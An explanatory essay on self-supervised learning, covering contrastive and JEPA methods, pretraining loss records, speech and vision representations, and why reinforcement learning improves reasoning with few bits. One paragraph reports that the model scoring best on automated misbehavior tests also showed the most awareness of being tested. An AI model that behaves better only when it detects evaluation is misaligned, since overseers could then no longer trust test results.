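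Van den Oord and colleagues showed that the loss also gives a lower limit on the mutual information between the two views:

mutual information ≥ log₂ K − average loss

A loss can't be negative, so this limit can't exceed log₂ K. Before the network looks at the pictures, all K positions are equally likely, so being told which one is correct supplies log₂ K bits. With 4,096 candidates, that is 12 bits per pair, only slightly more than the 10 bits of an ImageNet label. Each additional bit requires doubling the number of candidates, so 20 bits would take about a million.

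Two views of one photograph probably share much more than 12 bits. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) notes that the limit is a poor estimate in such cases, which are likely with natural images. But a better estimate doesn't seem to produce better features. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) changed the loss to measure mutual information accurately and found no improvement on later tasks. They attribute the success of contrastive learning to what the network learns about the relative likelihood of different pairings, whether or not it measures mutual information well.

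### Fresh views in every pass

Even if a contrastive target carries about as many bits as a label, the network may gain more from it over many passes because the target changes each time. The label "golden retriever" is the same on the hundredth pass as on the first, so it supplies at most 10 bits in total. Contrastive learning shows the network two new crops of the photograph among new alternatives on each pass, so a hundred passes over one photograph can supply up to 1,200 bits.

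That is a generous upper limit, because the crops overlap and the surprisal falls once the network matches them reliably. Supervised classifiers also benefit from new crops, as AlexNet did. A classifier can learn from a new crop that a paw or an ear is also evidence of a dog, but the label stays the same, and nothing in its training rewards telling two golden retrievers apart.

Designers also build their own knowledge into the questions. By distorting the colors, they make the network treat a brown dog and a reddish version of it as the same thing. This stops it from matching views by their overall color, which would let it reach a low loss without recognizing any objects. But the features may then be worse for a task in which color matters, such as judging whether fruit is ripe. Masked autoencoders depend much less on such choices. The network trained by He and colleagues reached 73.1% accuracy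 with only fixed-size crops, and adding color distortion to random crops lowered its accuracy.

LeCun and Misra considered the need for wrong candidates a major weakness. Two pictures can differ in so many ways that no practical set of wrong candidates covers them all.

### Predicting features

Joint-embedding prediction, or JEPA, drops the wrong candidates. Litman (2026), in *The Annotated JEPA*, builds a version for images step by step. Applied to the video of the cup, it would work like this:

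1. An encoder turns the first half of the clip into features.
2. A target encoder, often a near-copy of the first, turns the hidden second half into features.
3. A predictor uses the features from step 1 to guess the features from step 2.
4. The loss is the distance between the guess and the target features.

The network never has to produce a pixel. If the future is uncertain, LeCun's design lets the predictor take an extra input that selects one possibility, such as a bounce to the left. That input has to be small. LeCun warned that if it could hold as much information as the hidden half, the predictor could read the answer from it.

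Suppose the target encoder produces two features. One is the height of a cup, which the predictor can estimate with a squared error of 0.1. The other is random camera noise, equally likely to be +1 or −1. The best guess for the noise is always 0, which gives a squared error of 1. Training can't improve that guess, but the target encoder can lower the loss by shrinking the feature. Halving it reduces the error to 0.25, and setting it to 0 eliminates the error and removes the noise from the representation.

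JEPA is attractive because the network learns by itself to leave out what it can't predict. Unfortunately, it can also lower its error by leaving out the height of the cup. Halving that feature reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.025, and setting it to 0 removes the error. If nothing prevents it, the encoders can collapse, which means they give every clip the same features and the predictor is always right.

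Collapse also makes it impossible to give JEPA a fixed number of bits per sample. When a model predicts pixels, the data determines how much there is to predict. In JEPA, the network produces its own target, which could in principle retain most of the information in the clip or, after a collapse, none of it.

### Keeping the features apart

In his Harvard slides, LeCun sorted the remedies for collapse into four groups. Contrastive methods train the network to push away the features of wrong candidates. Clustering methods, such as SwAV, assign pictures to groups and require every group to have members, which is impossible if the network gives every picture the same features. Barlow Twins trains each feature to agree between two views of a picture and to be uncorrelated with the other features, so that the features don't all carry the same information.

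The fourth group, distillation, relies on making the target change slowly. In BYOL, the target encoder's weights are a running average of the main encoder's. After each step, for example, they might be 99% their old values and 1% the main encoder's current weights. The loss is used to adjust the main encoder and the predictor but not the target encoder, so training can't directly make the target easier to predict. But a collapsed network would still score perfectly, and LeCun wrote in 2021 that it was "not clear" why these methods don't collapse.

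*LeJEPA* (2025) replaces such devices with a rule about how the features of different pictures should be distributed. If each picture is a point whose coordinates are its features, the points should form an isotropic Gaussian, a cloud that is equally wide in every direction and has a bell-shaped density. *LeJEPA* proves that this distribution minimizes the worst-case error when the later task is unknown. If the cloud were much narrower in one direction than in the others, a linear probe would do badly on a task that depended on that direction.

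The loss has two parts:

average squared distance between each view's features and the mean for its picture + λ × SIGReg

The number λ sets the weight of the second part. SIGReg picks many random directions and measures where the features of each picture in the batch lie along them. It penalizes departures from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 along each direction. If the features have collapsed, all the pictures lie at the same position and the penalty is large.

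SIGReg is much simpler than a slowly changing target, but it protects against collapse less well than its theory suggests. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) built batches of 256 pictures with 64 features each, whose points lay in only 48 of the 64 dimensions. All of these batches passed SIGReg's test for a Gaussian distribution, as did 90% of the batches that used just 32 dimensions.

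Using more directions didn't help. In the 48-dimensional case, the variance of the points differs between directions, and Das and Chaudhari's formula puts this variation at about 0.010. With 256 pictures, random sampling alone produces variation of 2/256, or about 0.008, so the test can't reliably distinguish the real variation from sampling noise. With 1,024 pictures, the noise falls to 0.002, and SIGReg did reject these batches. A partial collapse like this is far less harmful than a complete one, and LeJEPA's features are useful in practice. But throughout training, its networks used noticeably fewer dimensions than they had available.

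Das and Chaudhari also argue that a perfect Gaussian is the wrong goal. Some pictures are ambiguous, and their views produce features that point in different directions. Giving those pictures shorter feature vectors reduces the first part of the loss, but in an isotropic Gaussian a vector's length is independent of its direction. Their replacement, PolarReg, controls the vectors' lengths and the angles between pictures separately and allows the two to be related. In a test on 100 ImageNet classes, a linear probe reached 78.9% with SIGReg, 80.0% with an early version of PolarReg that included the independence rule, and 81.0% with the same version without the rule. On the full ImageNet, PolarReg matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer passes and ended 1.8 points higher.

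Spreading the features out doesn't guarantee that they are useful. For example, the color of the light in a room is easy to predict from one half of a video to the other, and it varies between videos, so a feature that encodes it satisfies both parts of the loss. The features a JEPA learns still depend on which parts of the input the designers hide.

### What happened to the millions of bits

LeCun's estimate that self-supervised learning supplies millions of bits per sample came from the raw size of video frames. He now rejects predicting raw frames as a training task. According to the Chinese technology site Leiphone (2026), he told researchers in a keynote at the ECCV computer vision conference in September 2026 to give up generative models and turn to joint embedding. Leiphone's summary gives the example of a camera pointed at the corner of a room. The next frame depends on whether someone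 walks in or the light changes, and the current frame doesn't contain that information.

In the same talk, however, he still counted raw input. He estimated that a four-year-old has received about 10^14 bytes through some two million nerve fibers from the eyes, roughly as much as all the public text on the internet. The estimate assumes one byte per fiber per second, which gives that total for a child awake about eleven hours a day. Most of those bytes must be the kind of detail he wants networks to throw away.

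To deal with noise, LeCun proposes that an encoder should discard unpredictable detail and keep the structure that helps to predict and plan. He treats text differently because, as Litman explains, people have already compressed their knowledge into words, so there is less irrelevant detail to predict.

But if most of a clip's bits are worthless, as this reply implies, the total that made the cake analogy persuasive can't show that prediction teaches more than labels do. That depends on how many useful bits are left after the encoder discards the rest, which nobody can calculate from the size of a video file. The number may be far more than 10, since a clip of a falling cup shows its material, shape, speed and surroundings as well as its class. ELECTRA and contrastive learning show that a network can learn good features from targets with few bits, provided that the questions are varied and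 depend on the content. These results support LeCun's preference for self-supervised learning, but not his argument that it is better because it supplies more information per sample.

Discarding whatever is unpredictable is also risky, because some of it matters. Nobody can predict where the pieces of a broken cup will land, but a robot needs their positions to sweep them up. Training a JEPA only to predict the second half of the clip from the first would not push it to record those positions. If it also had to predict some frames after the break from others, it could predict the positions, because the pieces stay where they fell.

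## How broad the learned representations are in language, speech and vision

The evidence for broad representations is strongest in language. In speech, self-supervised learning reduces the need for labels most in languages with few transcripts. Vision is the hardest test because self-supervised networks are compared with very good ones trained on labels or captions.

### Language tests, 2018 to 2020

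In 2018 Alec Radford and three colleagues at OpenAI trained the first GPT to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books. They then fine-tuned it for twelve tests, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and it beat the best earlier systems on nine of them. The pretrained network averaged 74.7 points, while the same network trained from scratch on each test's labels averaged 59.9, so the gain came from pretraining rather than a better design.

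That year, Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder measured how much pretraining reduces the number of labels needed. In their best case, a pretrained network with 100 labeled examples performed as well as one trained from scratch on a hundred times as many.

GPT-3 did without fine-tuning in 2020. It read up to 32 solved examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, and scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests. BERT scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000 examples. (GPT-3 was about 500 times larger, so this isn't a fair comparison of training methods.)

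The tests behind these results are far too easy for current models, and a single model now answers questions, translates and writes code without separate training for each task. But current models also go through a great deal of training after pretraining, so their test scores don't show how much pretraining contributed.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

The loss of the pretrained model, before any reinforcement learning, is a more direct measure. AI companies rarely publish it, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, did in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that modern AI's many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. This is close to LeCun's view that prediction is the bulk of the cake.

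The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them on the same portion of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the published figure is the ordinary next-token loss, computed with natural logarithms. Dividing it by 0.693 converts it to bits.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reached 0.761, and an unreleased model reached 0.732. In bits per token, the loss fell from 1.43 for GPT-3.5 to 1.06 for the unreleased model.

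Most of the recent improvement came within a year. At METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of released models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because only a few of the models came out after February 2026. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) from the Swedish news site Techkoll.

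OpenAI may partly have been catching up. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once.

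Anthropic's figures give this explanation some support. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an internal model in November. The loss fell by about 0.02 a year until April 2026 and about 0.04 a year after that, so the rate doubled, while OpenAI's rose sevenfold. The two companies use different data and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. If the whole industry had sped up sevenfold, Anthropic's curve should have steepened more.

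The way a model divides text into tokens could also distort OpenAI's curve. Suppose two models each need 1,000 bits to encode the same file, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900. They predict the file equally well, yet the first has a loss of 1 bit per token and the second 1.11. OpenAI switched to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o, and thezvi notes a concern that the curve may not correct for this. If it doesn't, it understates the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. thezvi doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data.

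### What a lower loss shows about ability

The loss measures only how well a model predicts one company's code. According to overfeed.news, though, OpenAI says that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model whose loss was about 0.76. This suggests that models that predict code better also learn more that is useful elsewhere. But OpenAI was improving its other training methods at the same time, so we can't tell from the timing alone whether the lower loss produced these results.

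Models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability. This table sets OpenAI's losses against Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. 机器之心 reports both sets of figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

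o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o with practically the same loss, mainly because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts code better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, all with a loss of 0.279, score 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, concluded that loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on AI development. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he emphasizes that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage. He also said that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). A good predictor has learned a lot that later training can use, but its loss doesn't show how much that training will add.

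Public benchmark scores don't show the break of early 2026 either. On Epoch AI's index, o3 scored 147 in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155 in December, while the loss barely moved. By March 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 159. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers suggested in December 2026 that models also differ in how well they use long outputs. The loss measures one guess per token, whereas most benchmarks let a model write out its reasoning before it answers. A model can improve on benchmarks by using those extra tokens better, even if its guesses stay the same.

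Kaplan also published evidence closer to a transfer test. Anthropic put four pretrained models through later training as one group, then scored them for misbehavior in automated tests, where lower is better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, and the larger models scored 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67. One explanation is that better pretrained models generalize further from the same lessons about behavior. Kaplan calls this preliminary because the best-scoring model, Fable 5.2, also showed the most awareness of being tested.

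### Ten minutes of transcribed speech

The best-known example of self-supervised learning reducing the need for labels in speech is wav2vec 2.0, which Alexei Baevski and colleagues at Facebook published in 2020. The network receives a recording with parts of its features hidden and learns to pick out the right features for each gap. According to LeCun's Harvard slides, after pretraining on 960 hours of untranscribed speech, it achieved the same word error rate with 10 minutes of transcribed speech as the best earlier system did with 100 hours.

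Baevski and colleagues trained a speech recognizer with ten minutes of transcribed speech, made up of 48 short recordings. After pretraining on 960 hours of unlabeled audio, its error rate was 6.8% on clear audiobook recordings and 10.8% on harder ones, compared with 4.2% and 8.6% for the best earlier system. It roughly matched that system, with 4.8% and 8.2%, only after pretraining on about 53,000 hours. With an hour of transcripts, its error rates fell to 2.9% and 5.8%, clearly better than the earlier system, which used 100 times as many labels.

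That earlier system had also learned from 860 hours of speech without transcripts, so the comparison doesn't test self-supervised learning against pure supervision. wav2vec 2.0 also used a separate language model, trained on a large body of text, to choose the most plausible sequence of words. Without it, the system given ten minutes of labels got about 40% of the words wrong. The language model had learned by predicting words, so the result is still good evidence for self-supervised learning, but ten minutes of labels were enough only with both pretrained models.

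In 2021 Shu-wen Yang and colleagues introduced SUPERB, which tests speech networks on ten tasks rather than transcription alone. It keeps each network frozen and trains small classifiers on its features. With features from HuBERT, a close relative of wav2vec 2.0, the classifiers identified the speaker correctly 90% of the time among more than 1,000 people. They recognized emotion 68% of the time, compared with 35% for standard hand-designed sound features. The error rate for phonemes (the sounds that make up words) was 3.5% with HuBERT's features and 82% with the hand-designed ones. A network trained only to transcribe would need little information about the speaker's voice, so these results show that HuBERT's features are broad.

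### Transcripts on a larger scale

OpenAI instead used supervised learning for Whisper in 2022, training it on 680,000 hours of speech with transcripts from the web. On clear audiobook recordings, Whisper and a version of wav2vec 2.0 both had an error rate of 2.7%. On various other recordings, including phone calls and meetings, Whisper averaged 12.8% and wav2vec 2.0 29.3%.

This result seriously weakened the case that broad features and a few labels are enough. But all the transcripts used to train that version of wav2vec 2.0 came from audiobooks, whereas Whisper's came from many kinds of recording. The comparison therefore shows the value of varied labels, but it is weaker evidence of which network had better features.

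Self-supervised learning has a clearer advantage in languages with few transcripts. LeCun's slides include XLSR, which learned from recordings in many languages at once and made 72% fewer phoneme errors than the best earlier results on one multilingual test. On another, it reduced word errors by 16%. In 2023 Vineel Pratap and colleagues at Meta extended wav2vec 2.0 to more than 1,000 languages, using recordings of religious texts. In a comparison on 54 languages, their system made fewer than half as many word errors as Whisper and was trained on far fewer transcripts.

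Google reported a similar result that year. Its network, pretrained on 12 million hours of speech, matched or beat Whisper in many languages with about a seventh as much labeled speech. In November 2025 Meta released a larger system, based on wav2vec 2.0, that covers more than 1,600 languages and gets fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of them.

Self-supervised learning therefore remains useful despite Whisper's success. Few of the world's languages have hundreds of thousands of hours of transcribed speech, and in the others, pretraining on untranscribed recordings lets a model learn much more from the available transcripts.

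### Photographs with few labels

LeCun's slides also describe SEER, a vision network from 2021. Meta, then called Facebook, trained it on a billion random Instagram pictures without labels, then fine-tuned it on different shares of ImageNet's labels:

| Share of ImageNet labels | Labeled photographs per class | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 13 | 60.5% |
| 10% | About 130 | 77.9% |
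| 100% | About 1,300 | About 84% |

For comparison, a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained from scratch reaches about 25% accuracy with 1% of the labels and 56% with 10%. SEER was about fifty times larger, so not all of the difference comes from pretraining, but such a large network would normally overfit badly with 13 photographs per class.

In 2021, Linus Ericsson and two colleagues made a fairer comparison with labels by testing 13 self-supervised networks and one supervised network on 40 tasks. All used the ResNet-50 design, and most had trained on the same ImageNet photographs. The best self-supervised networks beat the supervised one on most tasks, but no single method was best overall, and accuracy on ImageNet was a poor predictor of results in tasks such as object detection.

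Labels also work well at a much larger scale. In 2023 Google trained a network with 22 billion weights on about four billion images, using labels that came partly from automatic systems. A linear probe on the frozen network reached 89.5% accuracy on ImageNet.

### Classification, segmentation and depth

In 2025, Siméoni and colleagues compared DINOv3 with the strongest networks trained on captions. These included Meta's Perception Encoder, which Daniel Bolya and colleagues trained on 5.4 billion captioned images, and Google's SigLIP 2, whose training also used some self-supervised tasks. They also tested Web-DINO, which David Fan, Shengbang Tong and colleagues trained without captions for *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*.

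They froze every network and trained only a linear layer for each task. In segmentation, the layer assigns each pixel to a category such as "wall" or "chair". The score measures how well the predicted areas overlap the true ones, up to a maximum of 100. In the depth task, the layer estimates how far away each point in a room is.

| Network | Learned from | Weights | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score | Depth error |
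|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Images | 6.7 billion | 88.4% | 55.9 | 0.31 m |
| Web-DINO | Images | 7 billion | 85.9% | 42.7 | 0.47 m |
| SigLIP 2 | Mostly captions | About 1 billion | 89.1% | 42.7 | 0.49 m |
| Perception Encoder | Captions | 1.9 billion | 89.3% | 38.9 | 0.59 m |

The caption-trained networks are slightly better at naming what a photograph shows, but DINOv3 is far better at locating things. Its segmentation score is 17 points higher than Perception Encoder's, and its depth error is about half as large. This is probably because a caption such as "a dog on a beach" names the main objects but rarely describes their outlines or distance from the camera.

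Self-supervised training alone doesn't explain DINOv3's lead. Web-DINO is about as large and also learned without captions, but its segmentation score is 13 points lower and no better than SigLIP 2's. DINOv3 used different images and an extra training step that kept the features of small patches from deteriorating. Such choices affected segmentation as much as the use of captions did.

Caption-trained networks may also contain more spatial information than their last layer shows. Bolya and colleagues found that Perception Encoder's best features for many tasks were in its middle layers. They made a second version that brings out its spatial features, partly by training it to imitate a network that outlines objects. This version scored 49.3 on segmentation, with a depth error of 0.36 meters. Those results are much closer to DINOv3's, though people had supplied many of the outlines that the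 imitated network learned from.

### Reading text in images

Networks trained on captions have usually been better at reading signs, labels and documents than networks trained to match two crops of a photograph. Captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, so learning to read helps a network match captions to pictures. Reading is less useful for matching crops, because one crop of a shop front may contain the word "bakery" while the other contains no text. Siméoni and colleagues found that DINOv3 was much better than its predecessor at recognizing logos, street signs and packaged products, but still worse than the caption-trained Perception Encoder.

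Fan, Tong and colleagues tested whether vision networks need captions for training by comparing self-supervised networks with caption-trained ones. They connected each frozen network to a language model, trained the language model to use the network's features, and asked it questions about pictures, charts and documents. The self-supervised networks did worse at small sizes but kept improving up to 7 billion weights, while the caption-trained ones leveled off at about 3 billion. At the largest sizes, the self-supervised networks scored slightly higher on average.

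The researchers then trained a self-supervised network on only the 1.3% of images that showed charts, tables or documents. It answered questions about text better than a caption-trained network of the same size that had learned from the full collection. A network can evidently learn to read without captions if it sees enough text. (The researchers used a vision-language model to find those images, so knowledge from captions still helped to choose the data.)

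### Human choices in the training data

Siméoni and colleagues trained DINOv3 without image labels, but people had considerable influence over which images were used. The team selected about 1.7 billion images from a pool of roughly 17 billion on Instagram, grouping similar images to get an even mixture of subjects and searching for images that resembled those in established research collections. A tenth of the training batches came entirely from ImageNet, whose creators had searched for pictures of each class and paid people to check them.

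They also measured the effect of this selection by training the same kind of network on different collections. Replacing a raw sample with the final mixture raised accuracy on ImageNet from about 85% to about 87%, and accuracy at identifying plant and animal species from about 70% to 87%. Random Instagram pictures probably contain few examples of most species, so a network has little chance to learn how they differ. An effect this large makes it hard to interpret any comparison between networks that learned from different pictures.

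Cropping, like color distortion, builds in a human assumption, in this case that the parts of a scene belong together. This assumption works well for a photograph of one dog, but less well for a street with a dog in one corner and a bus in another.

Model size matters less for segmentation than the table suggests. Siméoni and colleagues trained a network of 0.3 billion weights to imitate DINOv3, and it still scored about 55. But they first had to train DINOv3, which is more than twenty times larger.

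Captions are labels that are easy to collect, since people write them for their own reasons and a program can gather them from the web. They work well because they describe things people thought worth mentioning, which are often relevant to later tasks, and because hundreds of millions of them are available, rather than because each one supplies many bits. CLIP was trained to pick each image's caption from 32,768 candidates, which supplies at most 15 bits per pair, compared with 10 for an ImageNet label.

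### Experiments that change only the training signal

To isolate the effect of the training signal, researchers would have to keep the data, the network and the amount of computation the same. None of the comparisons described so far between self-supervised learning and labels or captions keeps all three the same. Ericsson and colleagues came close to matching the data and network design, but the self-supervised networks had usually trained for many more passes over the data than the supervised one.

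Fan, Tong and colleagues trained self-supervised and caption-trained networks of matching sizes on the same images, but the two methods used different amounts of computation. Their main self-supervised method processes several crops of each image and runs a second copy of the network to produce targets, while the caption-trained network processes each image once, along with a short text. The results show that training on captions isn't necessary for answering questions about images, but not which method learns more from the same amount of computation.

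In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues trained CLIP and SimCLR on the same images with the same kind of network, and matched details such as how they altered the pictures. When the dataset was large and the captions were descriptive and consistent, CLIP's features transferred better to new classification tasks, even when SimCLR had more images. Adding vague or inconsistent captions could make the features worse. The tests covered only classification, and the computation wasn't identical, because SimCLR processes two views of each image and CLIP also processes text.

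A completely equal comparison may not be possible, because the methods benefit from different things. With the same computing budget, a self-supervised network must train on fewer images or be smaller, and Fan, Tong and colleagues found that it benefits most from size. Researchers could instead give each method its best settings at several budgets and compare the curves separately for classification, segmentation, depth and reading.

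## Why reinforcement learning improves language models with so few bits

Reinforcement learning accounts for most of o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o on Anthropic's capability index, although a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt. It's puzzling that so little information improves reasoning so quickly.

Two groups of researchers approached the puzzle by measuring how little of a model RL needs to change.

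### One row and one column

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a model's weights and trains a small adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. In a rank-1 adapter, these matrices are a single column and a single row, so 8,192 numbers can adjust the about 16.8 million weights in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

For *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 competition mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards supplied at most

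10,000 × 32 = 320,000 bits

A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store 320,000 bits. As the researchers had predicted, training only the adapter gave the same accuracy as training all 8 billion weights. The result was the same on grade-school problems and in a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B, where the models also learned to backtrack and check their own work.

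Small adapters did worse in supervised fine-tuning, where they kept up with full training at first but fell behind at a point that depended on their size. This fits the bit count, because every token of a written demonstration supplies information, so demonstrations can fill an adapter's capacity. By the same count, the rewards used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes.

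### Thirteen parameters

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris and colleagues used much smaller adapters. They fixed a few random patterns of weight changes in advance and trained one number to set the strength of each. Many layers shared the same numbers. Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

With this adapter, RL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning raised it to 83%. With 120 numbers, RL reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning 84%.

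The model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, so the rewards could supply up to 90,000 bits, one per attempt. The adapter could store only 0.2% of that. The improvement therefore needed far less information than even RL can provide.

The 15-point gain may be an overestimate, though. Another table in the same paper, which takes its baselines from earlier work, lists GSM8K scores of 88.2% for the untrained model and 91.8% for the model with 13 trained numbers, a gain of 3.6 points. In that table, 76% is the starting score of a smaller model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu have criticized other RL studies for understating their baselines. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training. Otherwise, part of the gain may come from learning the test's format.

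The results on harder tests are more convincing. After training on difficult problems, the model with 13 trained numbers averaged 50.1% on six mathematics tests, compared with 40.3% before training and 55.2% when all 7.6 billion weights were trained. Training 13 numbers therefore gave about two-thirds of the full gain, though the 40.3% and 55.2% scores again came from another group's experiments.

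Morris and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers. Thinking Machines had used Llama for its main experiments because Qwen's mathematical pretraining makes it harder to tell what RL adds.

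### How rewards separate signal from noise

Morris and colleagues suggest that RL needs so few bits because rewards separate the useful features of a solution from the irrelevant ones. Suppose half of a model's attempts include a check of the answer and, independently, half begin with the word "First". Attempts with a check succeed 60% of the time and those without one 40%, while beginning with "First" makes no difference to the success rate.

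The average reward is 0.5, so the average advantage is +0.1 for an attempt with a check and 0 for one that begins with "First". These are the totals over a whole training run, with the typical random variation:

| | 1,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a check | 50 ± 11 | 5,000 ± 112 |
| Attempts beginning with "First" | 0 ± 11 | 0 ± 112 |

The push toward checking answers grows in proportion to the number of attempts, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. With enough attempts, the model learns to check its answers and learns almost nothing about the word "First".

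In supervised fine-tuning, a demonstration that begins with "First" and ends with a check trains the model to do both. Nothing in the loss indicates which of them made the solution work, so a small adapter has to use some of its capacity on wording. (The supervised models in this experiment also imitated solutions that they hadn't written. Morris and colleagues note that training on a model's own outputs might give different results.)

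This explains why the adapter can be small, but not why such a small change lets a model solve so many more problems. That depends on what the model could already do.

### Starting close to the goal

Pretraining lowers the loss on every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether a solution is right, whereas a reward measures success directly. A few bits about success can have a large effect if the model is already close to succeeding, and we can define "close" in bits.

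Imagine replacing a model with one that writes only the original's correct solutions, in the same proportions as before. If the original has a pass rate of p on a problem, the probability of each correct solution rises by a factor of 1/p. The two models then differ by

log₂(1/p) bits on that problem

If a model succeeds one time in ten, narrowing its outputs to the successful ones takes 3.3 bits, even if the solutions are thousands of tokens long. An untrained model that gives 100,000 tokens equal probability would need 16,600 bits to produce one particular solution of 1,000 tokens. Even though a correct solution can be written in many ways, an untrained model would in practice never produce one, so there would be nothing to reward.

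Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested how much the gains from RL depend on pretraining. They took copies of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, saved at different stages of pretraining, and gave each the same RL training on artificial arithmetic problems. A copy pretrained on 34 billion tokens gained 0.4 percentage points on average, while a copy pretrained on 3.9 trillion tokens gained 79.5 points from a starting accuracy of 2.5%.

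Accuracy alone doesn't show how close a model is to doing a task well. Two copies that both started at 3.5% accuracy reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs. Pretraining had evidently prepared one of them much better, although this didn't yet show in its answers.

*rSIM* (2025) reports a similar failure in a Qwen model with half a billion weights that showed no sign of strategies such as self-reflection. Its reward rose to about 0.3 during RL and then fell to zero. The model's very small size may also have contributed to the failure.

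### What a model can do in 256 attempts

If pretraining supplies so much of a model's ability, RL may add no new ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a test has two problems and the pretrained model solves each 5% of the time. RL raises the pass rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. With one attempt per problem, average accuracy rises from 5% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the pretrained model almost certainly solves both, while the RL-trained model solves only one.

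Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but pretrained models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On a test called Minerva, a pretrained model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts. During one training run, accuracy with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

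The researchers also checked whether the pretrained models were merely guessing. For 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that one pretrained model solved, at least one attempt had valid reasoning. The pretrained model also gave high probability to solutions written by the RL-trained model, although this comparison covered only two problems.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a small follow-up on 29 grade-school problems that a Qwen model failed before RL, when it always chose its most likely token, but solved afterward. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 random attempts. Most of the gain in short training came from better formatting, and longer training added a modest gain in reasoning.

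These studies are good evidence that RL mainly made existing solutions more likely in the models tested, which were open models that are small by current standards. Whether that counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so no solution is strictly absent before RL. But a solution that appears once in a million attempts is of little practical use, so raising its probability to one half gives the model an ability it effectively lacked. Even a correct answer among 256 attempts is useful only if someone can pick it out.

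### A few decisive words

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for exactly where RL changes a solution. Their 4-billion-weight pretrained model solved 10.0% of 120 problems from the AIME mathematics competition before RL and 19.3% after.

In one experiment, the pretrained model wrote the solutions while the RL-trained model ran alongside it. Whenever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the RL-trained model's choice replaced the pretrained model's. This changed about 4% of the tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL.

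Making the pretrained model begin with "Alright", the RL-trained model's usual opening, raised accuracy to 13.2%. This one word, which takes about 17 bits to pick out of a typical vocabulary, produced 35% of the gain from RL. Presumably it leads into a more careful style of working that the model had already learned.

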